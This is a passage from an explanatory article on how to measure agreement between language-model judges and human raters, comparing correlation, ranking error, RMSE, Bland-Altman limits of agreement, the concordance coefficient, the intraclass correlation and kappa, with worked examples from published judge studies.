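To avoid these problems, Cooper and colleagues use a measure they call the weighted pairwise ranking error rate. It compares two critiques of the same position at a time. If the human overall ratings are $h_a$ and $h_b$, with $h_a$ the higher, and the judge's are $j_a$ and $j_b$, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j_a > j_b \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(h_a - h_b) & \text{if } j_a = j_b \\ h_a - h_b & \text{if } j_a < j_b \end{cases}$$

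The losses are averaged over all pairs for a position, and then over positions. Swapping two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, because such a small difference may well be noise. Swapping the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument gives a loss of nearly 1.

Judges A, C and D from the earlier table all put the five items in the right order, so their ranking error is 0. Judge B has a lower RMSE than A, but its ranking error is 1.2 points, which is worse than the 1.0 a judge would get by giving every item the same rating.

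The ranking error is affected by fewer of a judge's habits than r is. It stays the same under any change to the judge's ratings that preserves their order, including one that squeezes only the top of the scale, which would usually alter r. It also compares only critiques of the same position, so a judge can be harsh about ethics and lenient about politics without increasing its ranking error. But positions with a single critique can't be used, and neither can pairs that the expert rated equally. The comparison of models in the 2025 paper uses 255 positions and 856 pairs.

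Cooper and colleagues therefore report a second measure, the custom weighted loss, which is built from absolute errors. Half of it is the error on the overall score. The rest comes from the other scores:

$$0.2\,|\text{centrality} \times \text{strength}| + 0.1\,|\text{clarity}| + 0.1\,|\text{correctness}| + 0.05\,|\text{dead weight}| + 0.05\,|\text{single issue}|$$

Each pair of bars means the absolute difference between the human and the judge on the quantity inside. The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often cannot tell whether a critique makes a strong point about a side issue or a weak point about the main one. If the human clarity score is below 0.5, only the errors on clarity and the overall score count, with equal weight, because someone who cannot follow a critique cannot reliably rate its other qualities.

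### Where the two rankings part

Cooper and colleagues report both measures for 28 models. The two rankings are similar overall (Spearman correlation about 0.85), and the same ten models are the top ten on both. Further down, some models rank very differently on the two measures. Lower is better on both measures, and the ranks in the table cover only these 28 models.

| Judge | Ranking error | Rank | Custom loss | Rank |
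|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 1 | 0.211 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 3 | 0.222 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 12 | 0.375 | 23 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 22 | 0.312 | 11 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 28 | 0.358 | 18 |

GPT-5 nano is close to random at ordering critiques, and its 95% confidence interval of ±0.021 reaches the random score. Yet it has a lower custom loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a slightly lower one than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.319), which ranks 11th on ordering. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite orders critiques no better than chance but also has a lower custom loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Relying on this loss would therefore be a bad way to choose a judge for picking the better of two critiques.

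This is the best evidence for the view that error size can mislead, but the custom loss also covers qualities other than the overall score and includes positions that have only one critique, so some of the movement in the table may come from those differences and not from scale use. Comparing ranking error with absolute error on the overall score alone, over the same critiques, would show how much.

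*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* contains a more direct example of a judge whose ratings are at the wrong level. One of its test sets included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen 3.6-27B rated them 0.72 on average, which is at least 0.62 too high. It rated equally bad human-written critiques 0.62 on average. Even so, its ranking error in a small preliminary test was 0.108, well below the 0.173 for random ratings in the earlier paper, although the critiques were not the same.

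But the overrating was partly a failure to tell good critiques from bad ones. Qwen gave 29% of the bad model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more, which left almost no room to place good critiques above them. After three rounds of training on the expert's ratings, it gave none of them a score that high. On one of the five ways of dividing the data, its ranking error on unseen critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and after twelve rounds it was 0.053. If Qwen's only fault had been generosity, there would have been no ordering mistakes for training to remove. So a large offset can be a symptom of poor discrimination, and a researcher who ignores it may miss a clue about what the judge gets wrong.

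### The public leaderboard

LMCA now makes up 60% of the public leaderboard that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The other 40% is split equally between a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent and a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. The LMCA dataset has grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

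Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the leaderboard's LMCA score is 100 times the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. The leaderboard uses neither of the two measures from 2025. Unlike the ranking error, the correlation can use positions with a single critique. It also compares critiques of different positions with each other, so a judge that is harsh about ethics and lenient about politics now loses points.

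On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6, with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.1. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, it would have needed an LMCA score of about 56 to reach that total, so its r was at least roughly 0.56. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores are well below 85, their estimate of what a judge could reach given the noise in the human ratings. They report that index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

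They also write that a score of 100 would mean the model had perfectly replicated the human ratings. That claim is too strong for a score based on r, because judges A, C and D from the earlier table would each score 100. The leaderboard shows which models' ratings correlate best with the experts', but the top model could still give every critique a rating that no expert would agree with.

### Crude judges that rank well

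Researchers often use a judge only to find out which of several AI systems is best. A judge with a large bias can still be useful for this. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares such a judge to a very strict teacher, who gives every student a lower mark than a colleague would but may rank the students in the same order.

Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges marked each answer correct or incorrect. Each judge's score for a model was the share of the model's answers it marked correct. Two of the judges were simple text-matching rules. One, called "contains", marked an answer correct if it included any of the official answers.

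On individual answers, "contains" and the small language model Mistral 7B were mediocre judges. Thakur and colleagues used Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure agreement, and multiplied it by 100. The two judges scored 64 and 66, compared with about 88 for the best judge and 96 for people. But when they ranked the nine models by total score, their rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human ranking. They did as well as GPT-4 Turbo and better than the strongest Llama judges, which had agreed with people much more often on individual answers. Even the best judges gave some models total scores up to 5 percentage points away from the human scores.

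Some of the nine models were easy to tell apart, since they ranged from a small version of Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, but most judges had more trouble separating the weaker ones. Researchers also can't assume that a judge's bias is the same for every model. Gemma 2B, the worst judge in the study, scored some models higher than people did and others much lower, and that kind of bias changes the ranking.

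The result is also weaker evidence for correlation than it may seem. Each model's score is a total over 400 answers, so many of a judge's mistakes on individual answers cancel out. This is how "contains" could rank models almost perfectly while rating individual answers poorly. A low r on individual answers would therefore have been a bad reason to reject it for ranking models. If the aim is to rank systems, the relevant correlation is between the judge's and humans' total scores for each system, and the correlation between their ratings of single answers can be a poor guide to it.

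### Uses that need the absolute score

Cooper and colleagues, who built LMCA, write in their 2025 paper that they are not yet sure which measure is best, and that some applications need the absolute score. Their example is finding out whether a model can write a very strong critique. A judge's score of 0.9 for the new critique shows this only if an expert would also give it roughly 0.9. A high r does not guarantee that, because the judge's scores may be offset from the expert's. A researcher who knows about the offset can sometimes correct for it afterwards.

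Cooper and colleagues already describe such a method, in which one model writes a new critique of a position and another model rates it. The rating model receives the rubric and the existing critiques of the same position, together with their human ratings. The researchers report that this produces fairly accurate ratings. The examples give the rating model some indication of what a 0.3 or a 0.9 looks like to an expert, which is information that a correlation discards.

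## The case for the size of the error

A judge that replaces human raters has to give the ratings people would have given. A high correlation does not guarantee this, and people usually act on the rating itself. If the pass mark is 6, a student with a 5 fails, whatever the other students got. Researchers who see judges as replacements for people therefore report the size of the error, as RMSE or MAE, and either give r less weight or omit it.

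### A pass mark and an offset of one point

Suppose people rate 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 10. Six essays get a 3, 16 get a 4, 24 get a 5, 24 get a 6, 16 get a 7, ten get an 8 and four get a 9. A judge rates every essay exactly one point higher than people did. Its Pearson correlation with the human ratings is 1. Its RMSE is also 1, compared with 1.51 for a baseline that gives every essay the mean human rating.

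| Pass mark | Passes on the human ratings | Passes on the judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 94 |
| 6 | 54 | 78 |
| 7 | 30 | 54 |
| 8 | 14 | 30 |

With a pass mark of 6, the pass rate rises from 54% to 78%, because all 24 essays that people rated 5 now pass. The effect depends on how many essays are just below the pass mark. The offset increases the number of passes by about a fifth at a pass mark of 5, and more than doubles it at 8. If the teacher were giving prizes to the best 14 essays, the offset would do no harm, because it doesn't change their order.

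Another judge has no offset, but at each level it rates half the essays one point too high and the other half one point too low. Its RMSE is also 1, and its r is 0.83. With a pass mark of 6, it passes the correct number of essays, 54, but 12 of them should have failed, and 12 of the essays it fails should have passed. That makes 24 wrong decisions, the same number as the first judge. The judge with the offset has a higher correlation and the same RMSE, but a school that wants an accurate pass rate needs the one without an offset. RMSE is therefore more useful when reported with the offset.

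If a company blocks chatbot replies that score 7 or more for harmfulness, a language model that rates replies one point too low will let through every reply that people would rate from 7 up to just under 8. Letting a harmful reply through is usually worse than blocking a harmless one, but RMSE counts a rating that is one point too low the same as one that is one point too high.

The error in a judge's average rating is, by definition, its offset. Judge B in the earlier table had an r of −0.22, yet its average rating was exactly right.

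An offset also distorts comparisons with earlier human scores. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B's offset was about 23 points out of 100. If people had rated GPT-2's answers one year and LLaMA-3-8B had rated the same answers the next, GPT-2 would have seemed to improve by about 23 points.

### Two instruments that correlate but do not agree

Medical researchers had this argument decades before language models. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) wrote that a high r between two measurements is not evidence that they agree. Doctors often want to replace a difficult measurement with an easier one, and many studies had offered a high r as that evidence. Other researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times by 2004.

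One of their examples is a pair of calipers that measures a fold of skin, and so gives twice the thickness of the fat under it. The readings correlate perfectly with the single thickness, but the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable. Another example compares two ways to estimate how many weeks a pregnancy had lasted at birth. The correlation was 0.85, yet babies at 35 weeks by one method were anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. A statistically significant correlation does not show that two methods agree, because it would be astonishing if two methods of measuring the same thing were unrelated.

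Their main example uses two meters for peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. Bland tested 17 colleagues and relatives on a large meter and a mini meter. The two meters' readings had an r of 0.94, and the points lie close to the line of perfect agreement on an ordinary scatter plot.

Bland and Altman recommend a different plot. For each person, it shows the difference between the two readings on the vertical axis and their average on the horizontal axis. They use the average because neither meter gives the true value, and the average is the best available estimate of it. They then calculate the limits of agreement:

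$$\text{limits of agreement} = \bar d \pm 2\,s_d$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between the limits. For the two meters, $\bar d$ was −2.1 litres per minute and $s_d$ was 38.8, so the limits were −79.7 and 75.5. The two meters' readings could differ by nearly 80 litres per minute, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use.

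The limits are imprecise because the sample had only 17 people. The 95% confidence interval for the lower limit runs from −114 to −45 litres per minute. But even the end of each interval nearest zero is a difference of more than 40 litres per minute.

Part of the disagreement was noise within each meter. Bland took every reading twice, and the differences between repeats imply that two meters with no other disagreement would still have had limits of about ±50. The same complication arises when comparing a judge with a single human rater.

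A new method can replace an old one even if their measurements differ slightly on average. Bland and Altman also compared two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood, which differed by 0.42 percentage points on average. The limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, which they judged narrow enough for the new method to replace the old one.

### Judges on the difference plot

For a judge, $\bar d$ is the offset and $s_d$ is $\sqrt{\text{MSE} - \bar d^2}$. The limits of agreement therefore contain the same information as the RMSE and the offset together, but express it as the range where most individual errors fall.

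Judge A adds two points to every human rating, so its points on the plot form a flat row at a height of 2. Its differences do not vary, so both limits equal 2. Judge C doubles each item's distance from the mean, so its differences are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and its points form a rising line. Its offset is 0 and its $s_d$ is 1.41, so the limits are −2.83 and 2.83. These limits describe judge C badly, because its rating is always correct for an average item and always two points too high for the best one. Bland and Altman warn that the calculation assumes the differences do not change systematically along the scale, so a researcher should look at the plot before calculating limits.

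The slope of the plot depends on the two spreads. Let $m_i$ be the average of the two ratings of item *i*. Multiplying each difference's deviation from its mean by the deviation of $m_i$ from its own mean, and averaging over the items, gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)(m_i-\bar m)=\frac{s_j^2-s_h^2}{2}$$

The points therefore tend to rise when the judge's spread is larger than the human spread, and fall when it is smaller. The height of the points gives the offset, and their scatter around the trend comes from an imperfect correlation, so one plot shows all three parts of the squared error. But a rising trend does not prove that a judge exaggerates, because random noise in its ratings also increases its spread.

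### Moral ratings that correlate almost perfectly

Psychologists have debated whether a language model could replace the people who fill in their questionnaires. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an early result that seemed encouraging. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation (r) of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings.

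Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study, led by Matthew Grizzard and published in *Scientific Reports*. The study compared how two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rated 60 moral, immoral or neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human ones but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

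The models also used little of the scale. One gave only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because an average over many people can take far more values than a single answer. More seriously, the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently. The count of 52 shows how common the gaps were, but not their size in points.

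Schröder and colleagues ran a similar test using 30 of the scenarios from Dillion and colleagues. They edited the wording so that all the scenarios had the same format, and collected new ratings on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The correlations between human ratings and those of four language models were between 0.97 and 0.99. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.99, but its RMSE, calculated from the paper's figures, was 1.00 point.

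Almost none of that error came from the offset, which was only −0.15. About 78% of the squared error came from the difference in spread, with GPT-4o-mini's ratings having a spread of 3.8 points and people's 2.9. The model gave a more extreme rating than people did in 29 of the 30 scenarios. For example, people gave an average of −1.96 to a man who whips his pony for breaking loose, while GPT-4o-mini gave −3.58. The limits of agreement are about −2.1 and 1.8, on a scale eight points long.

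The correlation of 0.99 is also easier to reach than it sounds, because all 30 scenarios were clearly good or clearly bad. A judge that gave +4 to every good scenario and −4 to every bad one would also have reached 0.99. This explains how a model that uses very few distinct scores can correlate almost perfectly with people.

Correlation did detect another fault in the same experiment. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of each scenario by altering a few words, such as turning "to shame him" into "to shave him" in a sentence about cutting off an old man's beard. People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across the reworded scenarios, the correlations between models and people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

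### Exaggeration and compression

The two models in Grizzard's study are old, but newer ones also exaggerate. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. People rated gratitude 1.33 points higher when someone needed help urgently than when the help was unnecessary. The models' gaps ranged from 1.16 to 1.83 points, and ten of the 12 exceeded the human gap by a statistically clear margin. Yet the models understated how much gratitude ratings depend on whose perspective people judge from. The same set of ratings can therefore exaggerate one difference and understate another, which a comparison of overall spreads could miss.

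Models can also exaggerate human preferences when they make choices instead of giving ratings. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, models chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The choices of GPT-4 versions from 2023 and early 2024 mostly showed the same preferences as people's choices, but often more strongly. For example, the preference for saving humans over animals measured above 0.9 in these versions, compared with 0.6 in people.

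Other judges have the opposite fault. When a range of models rated about 50 social-science papers that human experts had evaluated, their most consistent error was pulling extreme ratings towards the middle. A likely cause is training that discourages models from giving confident, extreme answers. A journal using such a judge to find outstanding papers might find hardly any, even if the judge put the papers in roughly the right order.

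Pearson's r is not affected by exaggeration or compression if the ratings stay on a straight line. Judge C exaggerates and judge D compresses, and both have an r of 1. RMSE is affected by both, but it penalizes exaggeration more. A judge with an r of 0.55 has an RMSE of 0.84 times the spread of the human ratings if it compresses its ratings by the amount that minimizes RMSE, and 1.13 times if it exaggerates by about 30%, as GPT-4o-mini did. Compression can therefore lower the RMSE while making the judge useless for a high threshold. With a pass mark of 6.5, one of the five items in the earlier example would pass on the human ratings, but none would pass on judge D's.

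### Published error sizes

Tiwari's study of two small judges shows how the choice of measure can affect a comparison. Overall, Qwen2.5-7B had both the higher correlation and the lower MAE, 18.64 points compared with LLaMA-3-8B's 27.71. But on the 60 answers that tested whether GPT-2 had followed an instruction, LLaMA-3-8B had the higher correlation (0.462 compared with 0.154) and the higher MAE (24.64 compared with 16.39). A correlation from 60 answers is imprecise, so a new sample could reverse which judge has the higher one. The difference in MAE on these answers, about eight points, is similar to the overall difference of about nine.

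The human ratings are unlikely to have caused errors of this size, since the correlation between pairs of the nine raters averaged 0.967. The model judges were also consistent. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers. Its errors were stable, so averaging more of its scores would not remove them.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, use error size to compare five ways of prompting a judge. They tested the methods on four sets of expert-graded material. The sets use different scales, so the paper reports a normalised MAE, which expresses the error as a share of the scale.

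GPT-4.1 did well with the simplest method, a single prompt containing the grading rubric. On HarmBench, which tests whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, its normalised MAE was 0.098, or about 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 3. On TwistDNA, where the judge grades an AI agent's attempts to order DNA from a supplier, it was 0.038, or about 0.2 points out of 6.

Dev and colleagues also asked whether a judge could replace nonexpert human graders. Error size is the natural measure for this question because school essays need grades, not just a ranking. On these essays, GPT-4.1's normalised MAE was 0.134, compared with 0.159 for three administrative assistants. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that three people are a very small sample of nonexpert graders.

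### The constant baseline as a minimum

People who prefer correlation reply that a judge may have a low error only because it has learned the average rating. A report can address this by also giving the error of a constant baseline, which predicts the average rating for every item.

Experts graded the school essays from 1 to 6. If their grades followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, giving every essay the average grade would produce an MAE of 0.8 points, or 16% of the distance from 1 to 6. That would match the administrative assistants' error and be only slightly worse than GPT-4.1's. Dev and colleagues compare their judges with other language models and with nonexpert people, but not with a constant grade, so it is unclear how much of the essay result reflects actual judgement.

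Their TwistDNA results may include an accidental constant baseline. One of the five methods uses DSPy, software that rewrites a judge's prompt automatically. With this method, four models had the same normalised MAE, 0.188, and the same test statistics to four decimal places, most likely because all four gave every attempt the same score. If so, GPT-4.1's error of 0.038 with the simple prompt was only a fifth of the error from a constant score, which is good evidence that the model could tell successful attempts from failed ones.

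When a study leaves out the baseline, a reader can sometimes rule out that the judge beat it. For a given r and offset, the lowest possible MSE is $\text{offset}^2 + (1-r^2)s_h^2$. This is below the baseline's $s_h^2$ only if

$$|\text{offset}| < r\,s_h$$

In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B had an offset of 23.04 and an r of 0.275. With those values, it could have beaten a baseline judge that gave every answer the average human rating only if the human ratings had a spread of more than 84 points. The spread cannot exceed 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, so LLaMA-3-8B did worse than the baseline. Qwen2.5-7B could have beaten the baseline only if the human ratings had a spread of more than 28 points, about that of ratings spaced evenly from 0 to 100, and the spread of its own ratings was close to ideal.

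A judge can beat the baseline and still be a poor replacement for human raters. The two flow meters had an RMSE of 38 litres per minute, a third of the constant baseline's 113, but Bland and Altman still rejected using them interchangeably. The acceptable RMSE depends on how large an error the user can tolerate, which they recommend deciding before the test. For the meters, they thought differences of up to 10 litres per minute would not affect a patient's treatment, while differences of 100 probably would. For an exam, the tolerable error depends on how many students are close enough to the pass mark for the error to change their result.

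## The case for a single agreement coefficient

Because r is unaffected by an offset and RMSE can favor ratings near the average, some researchers prefer a single agreement coefficient. It reaches 1 only when the judge gives every item exactly the human rating, and it is lowered by mistakes in the order of the items, an offset, or a difference in spread. The best-known versions are the concordance coefficient, the intraclass correlation and kappa, whose formulas can be almost identical for numerical ratings.

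### The concordance coefficient

Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for comparing two sets of readings of the same things. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,r\,s_j s_h}{s_j^2+s_h^2+\text{offset}^2}$$

The CCC measures how closely the plotted ratings follow the 45-degree line through the origin, where the two ratings are equal, while r measures how closely they follow any straight line.

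Subtracting the CCC from 1 puts $s_j^2+s_h^2+\text{offset}^2-2\,r\,s_j s_h$ on top of the fraction, which is the MSE. So

$$1-\text{CCC} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_j^2+s_h^2+\text{offset}^2}$$

The denominator is the average MSE the judge would have if its ratings were shuffled among the items. The CCC is therefore the fraction by which the judge's actual MSE is lower than that average. In Kolling and colleagues' study of word properties, the models' MSE with no sentence was 2.59, compared with 6.53 after shuffling, so the CCC was 1 − 2.59/6.53 = 0.60. The older human ratings had a CCC of about 0.74, and the gap between these two CCCs is much wider than the gap between the two correlations.

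The CCC is also r multiplied by a correction factor of at most 1, so it is never further from zero than r. The factor falls as the offset grows or the spreads become less similar. The table gives the CCC for the four judges from the earlier example and for the constant baseline.

| Judge | r | RMSE | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adds two points) | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| B (wrong order, near the middle) | −0.22 | 1.67 | −0.17 |
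| C (doubles distances from the mean) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| D (halves distances from the mean) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Constant baseline | undefined | 1.41 | 0 |

Judge B has a better RMSE than judge A but a worse concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Judge C has the same RMSE as the constant baseline, although C puts the items in the same order as the human ratings do and the baseline gives every item the same rating. C's CCC is 0.80, and the baseline's is 0.

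### Caution and exaggeration

The CCC also avoids a problem that makes some researchers distrust squared error, which can reward a judge for keeping its ratings close together. With no offset and a given r, the CCC is highest when the judge's ratings have the same spread as the human ratings. Halving the spread of the earlier judge with an r of 0.5 lowers its RMSE, but also lowers its CCC from 0.50 to 0.40.

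However, for a given size of error the CCC favours exaggeration. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square*, worked out the range of CCCs that one MSE allows. If x is the RMSE divided by the human spread, the limits are

$$\text{highest} = \frac{2(1+x)}{1+(1+x)^2} \qquad \text{lowest} = \frac{2(1-x)}{1+(1-x)^2}$$

The CCC is at its upper limit when a judge exaggerates every item's distance from the human mean by the same proportion, and at its lower limit when the judge shrinks every distance by the same proportion. If the RMSE is half the human spread, the CCC can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. Judge D is at the bottom of that range. A judge that rated the five items 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 8 would have the same RMSE as D but be at the top. So a judge with a lower MSE than another may also have a lower CCC.

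An offset strengthens the effect, because the spread that maximizes CCC is then $\sqrt{s_h^2+\text{offset}^2}$, which is wider than the human spread. Stretching Judge A's ratings could raise its CCC from 0.50 to 0.58, even though its RMSE would rise from 2.00 to 2.25.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a model of where ratings come from. Each rating is the overall mean, plus the item's true distance from that mean, plus the rater's bias, plus noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive two versions from this model:

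$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{bias}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. The version for absolute agreement requires identical scores, while the version for consistency allows one rater to score a constant amount above the other, as Koo and Li (2016) explain in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*.

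With one judge and one reference rating for each of *n* items, the usual estimates simplify to

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{2\,r\,s_j s_h}{s_j^2+s_h^2+\text{offset}^2-\text{MSE}/n} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{2\,r\,s_j s_h}{s_j^2+s_h^2}$$

Judge A has a consistency of 4/4 = 1 and an absolute agreement of 4/7.2 = 0.56. With hundreds of items, MSE/*n* is negligible, so absolute agreement is the CCC. Pandit and Schuller mention a 1997 critique by Nickerson, who compared the CCC with the existing ICCs and questioned how much it added to them.

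Consistency is stricter than r because a difference in spread lowers it, although an offset does not. Judge C, for example, has an r of 1 but a consistency of 0.80.

Which version of the coefficient to use depends on whether the order of the ratings or their level matters, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains for ratings of faces. A researcher therefore has to decide which matters before computing the coefficient, even though using a single coefficient was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

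Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when raters are biased, because the difference between them shows the bias. This is sensible advice, but following it means reporting two numbers instead of one.

### Kappa, plain and weighted

Cohen's kappa is for ratings that fall into categories, such as pass and fail. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each category, then

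$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The judge in the first worked example rated the five items 3, 5, 4, 7 and 6 and matched the human rating on one of them, so $p_o$ is 0.2. The judge and the humans each used every rating from 3 to 7 once, so $p_e$ is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, and kappa is 0. By this measure the judge did no better than chance, although all its ratings were within one point of the human ratings.

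Plain kappa gives no credit for near misses. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that does. Every disagreement gets a weight according to how serious it is, and

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\text{average weight of the actual disagreements}}{\text{average weight expected by chance}}$$

If the weight is the size of the miss in points, the judge's actual average is 0.8 and the chance average is 1.6, so weighted kappa is 0.50. If the weight is the squared miss, the averages are 0.8 and 4, and weighted kappa is 0.80. The same five pairs of ratings have a kappa of 0, 0.50 or 0.80, depending on the weights. With squared weights, kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the shuffled MSE, which is exactly the CCC.

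Researchers describe the same value very differently depending on the coefficient, which is odd given how much the coefficients overlap. A kappa of 0.85 is "almost perfect" on the most widely used scale, while an ICC of 0.85 is "good" on Koo and Li's. MedCalc, a statistics program, lists a scale for the CCC on which anything under 0.90 is "poor". The number and the formula behind it are a better guide for the reader than these labels.

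### A model that learned the average

Tchuindjo and Khattab (2025), in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, make a good practical case for the CCC. They compared language models on three scoring tasks that require careful reading:

- finding how far into a wrong mathematical solution the first mistake comes
- scoring which of two AI answers is better, from −2 to 2, against the average of three human judges
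- grading school essays from 1 to 5

The first task has no human rating as its standard, but the formulas work in the same way.

One approach was to prompt GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 with detailed instructions, and the other was to fine-tune NeoBERT, a much smaller model with 250 million parameters, on up to 500 scored examples. Tchuindjo and Khattab report the CCC together with the normalised MSE (NMSE), which is the MSE divided by the variance of the reference scores. The constant baseline has an NMSE of 1. The results below are averages of three runs on 750 test items, with NeoBERT trained on the 500 examples.

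| Task | NeoBERT NMSE | NeoBERT CCC | GPT-4.1 NMSE | GPT-4.1 CCC | GPT-5 NMSE | GPT-5 CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical mistakes | 1.01 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Comparing two answers | 1.02 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 0.31 |
| Essays | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 1.53 | 0.40 |

On the mathematical mistakes, NeoBERT had a lower error than GPT-4.1. But its predictions fell in a narrow band around the average, so it had learned almost nothing about where the mistakes were. This is obvious from its CCC, which was 0.06 compared with 0.52 for GPT-4.1. NeoBERT did poorly mainly because it lacked data. With 1,500 examples of compared answers, its NMSE fell to 0.60 and its CCC rose to 0.66.

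The second row is harder to interpret because GPT-5 had three times NeoBERT's CCC but more than twice the constant baseline's squared error. The CCC is evidence that GPT-5 had picked up something about the answers, but not that its scores were usable.

Readers also can't tell from the two numbers what was wrong. Dividing the NMSE by 1 − CCC gives the CCC's denominator in units of the human variance. For GPT-5 this is about 3.2, of which the human ratings contribute 1 and GPT-5's spread and offset contribute the other 2.2. So its scores varied about one and a half times as widely as the human ones, or had a large offset, or some of both. Tchuindjo and Khattab describe GPT-5's scores on this task as bunched near the middle of the scale, which suggests an offset.

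The CCC can also rise only slightly when a model's ratings improve a lot. Tchuindjo and Khattab's own method has a model rewrite its prompt after studying its worst mistakes, then trains a small network to combine three of its scores. For GPT-4.1 on the compared answers, this cut the NMSE from 2.18 with a basic prompt to 0.80, which took the model from much worse than the constant baseline to better than it. The CCC rose only from 0.47 to 0.52.

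### Screening 54 judges

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used kappa to decide which language models judge as people do. Three experts scored 1,994 answers from AI question-answering systems as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a correct answer to each question for comparison. Each of 54 models scored every answer twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second, and Han and colleagues averaged the two scores.

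The first step required an r of at least 0.80 with the three experts' average ratings, and 36 models passed. In the second step, Han and colleagues computed each model's kappa with each expert and averaged the three values. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. A model passed if its average kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average, and 27 did. Of these, 23 were within one standard deviation of the experts' average. The other four were more than one standard deviation above it, so they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another.

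Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough to validate a judge. To illustrate, they describe a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 too low and has an r of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. None of the 54 real judges resembled it. Every model with an r of 0.826 or more passed the second step and every model with an r of 0.823 or less failed, so a cut-off of 0.825 on r would have selected the same 27 models without computing kappa.

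Kappa did separate some of the weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-mini-4B had almost the same r, 0.670 and 0.671, but kappas of 0.532 and 0.615. But this task has only a three-point scale and a correct answer to check against, so a competent judge has little room to be harsh or generous. A test of essay grading might have supported Han and colleagues' argument better.

The count of 27 models also depends on the chosen limit. Accepting models within half a standard deviation, or above it, would have left 18, and widening the limit to 1.96 standard deviations would have accepted 33. The standard deviation itself comes from only three pairs of experts.

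### Choosing a rating scale

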